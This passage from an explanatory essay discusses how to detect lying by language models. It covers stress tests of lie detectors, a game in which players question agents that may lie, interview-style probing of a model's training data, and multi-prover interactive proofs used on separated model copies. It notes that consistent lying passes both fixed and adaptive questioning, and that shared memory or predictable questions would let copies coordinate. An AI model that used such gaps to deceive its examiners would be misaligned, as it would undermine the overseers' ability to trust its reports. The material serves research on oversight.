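Detectors that read internal numbers face a similar problem. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests eight of them, none of which questions the model, in cases where truth conflicts with some other feature. In one test, the model has to put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the detector compares "(13)", which is true but breaks the rule, with "[11]", which is false but follows it. A detector that has learned to recognise obedience instead of truth will rate "[11]" higher. Of the other two tests, one made false answers more likely and one gave a character a false belief. Every detector failed at least one of the three. Pacchiardi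 and colleagues' detector is open to the same objection, because a disposition to keep lying usually accompanies a lie but isn't the same thing.

### When people do the questioning

People do little better than chance when they question models directly. In the game by Candussio and colleagues, one of two agents is allowed to lie, and each player could ask each agent up to four questions. Players who asked all eight identified the liar 56.4% of the time, almost the same as the 56.6% for all players.

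The players used tactics like a detective's, and none clearly helped. In 65% of games, players put many of the same questions to both agents, but winners did this hardly more than losers. Players who mentioned specific facts of the case won 52.8% of the time, compared with 59.5% for those who didn't. Players who accused an agent directly won 50.6% of the time, compared with 60.2% for the rest, though with about 150 such games the gap could be chance. The strongest single clue was that the lying agent asked three times as many questions back as the honest one. This clue concerned the manner of the answers, which cross-examination usually ignores.

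### Interrogating a model about what it has read

Interviewing methods can also help show what a model knows. In *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, Zhu and Yang (2026) tested whether a model's training text had covered a particular person or organisation. They gave the model a name and a list of related names, and asked who or what the first one was. A program varied the prompts and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. They assumed that a model that has read about someone will keep giving the same facts.

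| Variation | Interview practice behind it |
|---|---|
| Different sampling temperatures | Questioning several witnesses separately |
| The clues in a different order | Having a witness recall events in a different order |
| Different selections of clues | Asking for another perspective |
| Clues added one at a time | Disclosing evidence gradually |
| One clue replaced with a false one | Bluffing with false evidence |

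The tests used models with public training text. Of the methods tested, reordering the clues worked best for people. It got 93% of cases right with one classifier and scored 0.97 on the guessing scale with another. All the methods did worse on organisations.

Part of this success may not come from memory. The clues about a real person all came from that person's Wikipedia page, but for an invented person, the researchers joined halves of two real names and took each clue from a different page. Clues from one page fit together, so a model could build a consistent story from them without having read about the person.

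If the method holds up, it would help determine whether a model is lying, which comparing verdicts can't settle. A model that denies M's liver damage after reading the later trial is more likely to be lying than one that read only the early reports, though the first model may have disbelieved the trial.

### What follow-up questions add

Zhu and Yang decided against letting the examiner adapt its questions because branching conversations are hard to reproduce and compare, and one early mistake can misdirect the rest of the questioning.

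The main benefit of adapting is that the examiner needs fewer questions. Take the model that calls each of 100 medicines safe but denies that all 100 are. An examiner can ask whether medicines 1 to i are all safe, using each answer to halve the range of i, and needs at most seven further questions to find three answers that can't all be right. A fixed list would have to include this question for every i from 2 to 99, which makes 98 questions. In general, if an examiner asks q yes-or-no questions and chooses each one based on the earlier answers, there are as many as 2^q − 1 different questions that might come up, and a fixed list must contain all of them to be sure of the same result.

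But follow-up questions can't find a contradiction that isn't there. If a model gives each question a settled answer in a fresh conversation, its answers are in effect fixed before the examiner starts, so a long enough list of questions written in advance would find every contradiction that a clever examiner could. A model that lies consistently would pass both tests. This is less clear within a single conversation, where earlier questions can change later answers, and a model questioned hard may contradict itself on something it would otherwise have answered consistently. Adaptive questioning also gives no estimate of how often a model fails, for the same reason that the search for bad chess positions gave none.

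A police interviewer must choose whether to disclose evidence to a suspect early, but an examiner can stop a model's conversation just before the disclosure and continue it twice, once with the evidence and once without. Suppose the examiner holds blood-test results from M's trial. Without seeing them, the model says that every patient's tests were normal. After seeing them, it says that two patients had abnormal tests because of an earlier illness. At least one account is false, and the examiner's disclosure seems to have prompted the second. An honest model might also change its account, but it would probably say that the results were new to it.

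### Separated copies that share a story

Police separate suspects so that neither can hear the other's answers. Copies of a model are easier to separate, since copies in different conversations share no memory unless the software around them provides one. But they share all their weights, and so any story learned in training. Two people who falsely claim to have had lunch together must each invent the details they forgot to agree on, and their answers may conflict. Copies that decode greedily will usually invent the same details when asked the same question, so their agreement is no better evidence than one witness repeating an answer. The examiner should therefore ask each copy different but connected questions.

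Computer scientists have worked out what questioning suspects separately can achieve when the suspects have agreed on everything in advance. Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson introduced multi-prover interactive proofs in 1988. A verifier with limited computing power questions two provers, who try to convince it of a claim whether or not the claim is true. The provers can have unlimited computing power and agree on any strategy beforehand, but they can't communicate once the questions begin.

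Suppose they claim that three colours are enough for a map of France, Belgium, Germany and Luxembourg on which no two neighbours share a colour. The claim is false, because all four countries border each other. The verifier proceeds as follows:

1. It picks one of the six borders at random and asks prover A for the colours of the two countries.
2. It picks one of those two countries at random and asks prover B for its colour.
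3. It accepts if A's two colours differ and B's colour matches A's.

Whatever the provers agreed, B's strategy assigns each country one colour, and with only three colours, two of the countries must share one. The verifier picks the border between those two with probability at least 1/6. A has to name two different colours, so A disagrees with B about at least one of the countries, and the verifier asks B about that country with probability at least 1/2. Each round therefore exposes the lie with probability at least 1/12, and 35 rounds expose it with probability above 95%. This bound holds for every choice of colours, so it also holds if the provers choose at random.

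A single prover who heard both questions could name two different colours for the first and repeat the matching one for the second. B can't do this, because a question about Luxembourg doesn't reveal which of its three borders A was asked about.

With four countries, the verifier could ask for the whole map, but separating the provers matters when the full answer is too long to read. In 1990 Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that two separated provers can convince a verifier of claims whose written proofs would be exponentially long. A single prover can convince it only of claims that a computer could check with a moderate amount of memory, a class that most researchers believe is smaller.

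Two fresh conversations with one model act like two provers whose agreed strategy is the model's weights. Shared weights don't weaken the proof, since it allows for a fully shared strategy. A memory feature or a shared file would weaken it, because the copies could then pass messages. Predictable questions would also weaken it, because each copy could guess what the other was asked.

The method catches the provers because the verifier knows the map, and every set of answers they could give breaks a rule somewhere. A hospital manager could use it on a model that claims to have found a valid rota for thousands of shifts. The manager knows the rules and can ask one copy of the model who works each of two overlapping shifts and another copy who works one of them. If no valid rota exists, some pair of questions will expose the claim. However, with 10,000 overlapping pairs, this simple version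 guarantees only a 1 in 20,000 chance of detection per round, so 95% confidence takes about 60,000 rounds. Stronger versions need fewer rounds but require the provers to answer questions about an encoded form of the solution, which would be much harder for a language model than saying who works a shift.

The denial that M damages the liver breaks no rule that the examiner knows. It is true in some possible world, and both copies can describe that world, so their answers will match for any pair of questions the examiner draws.
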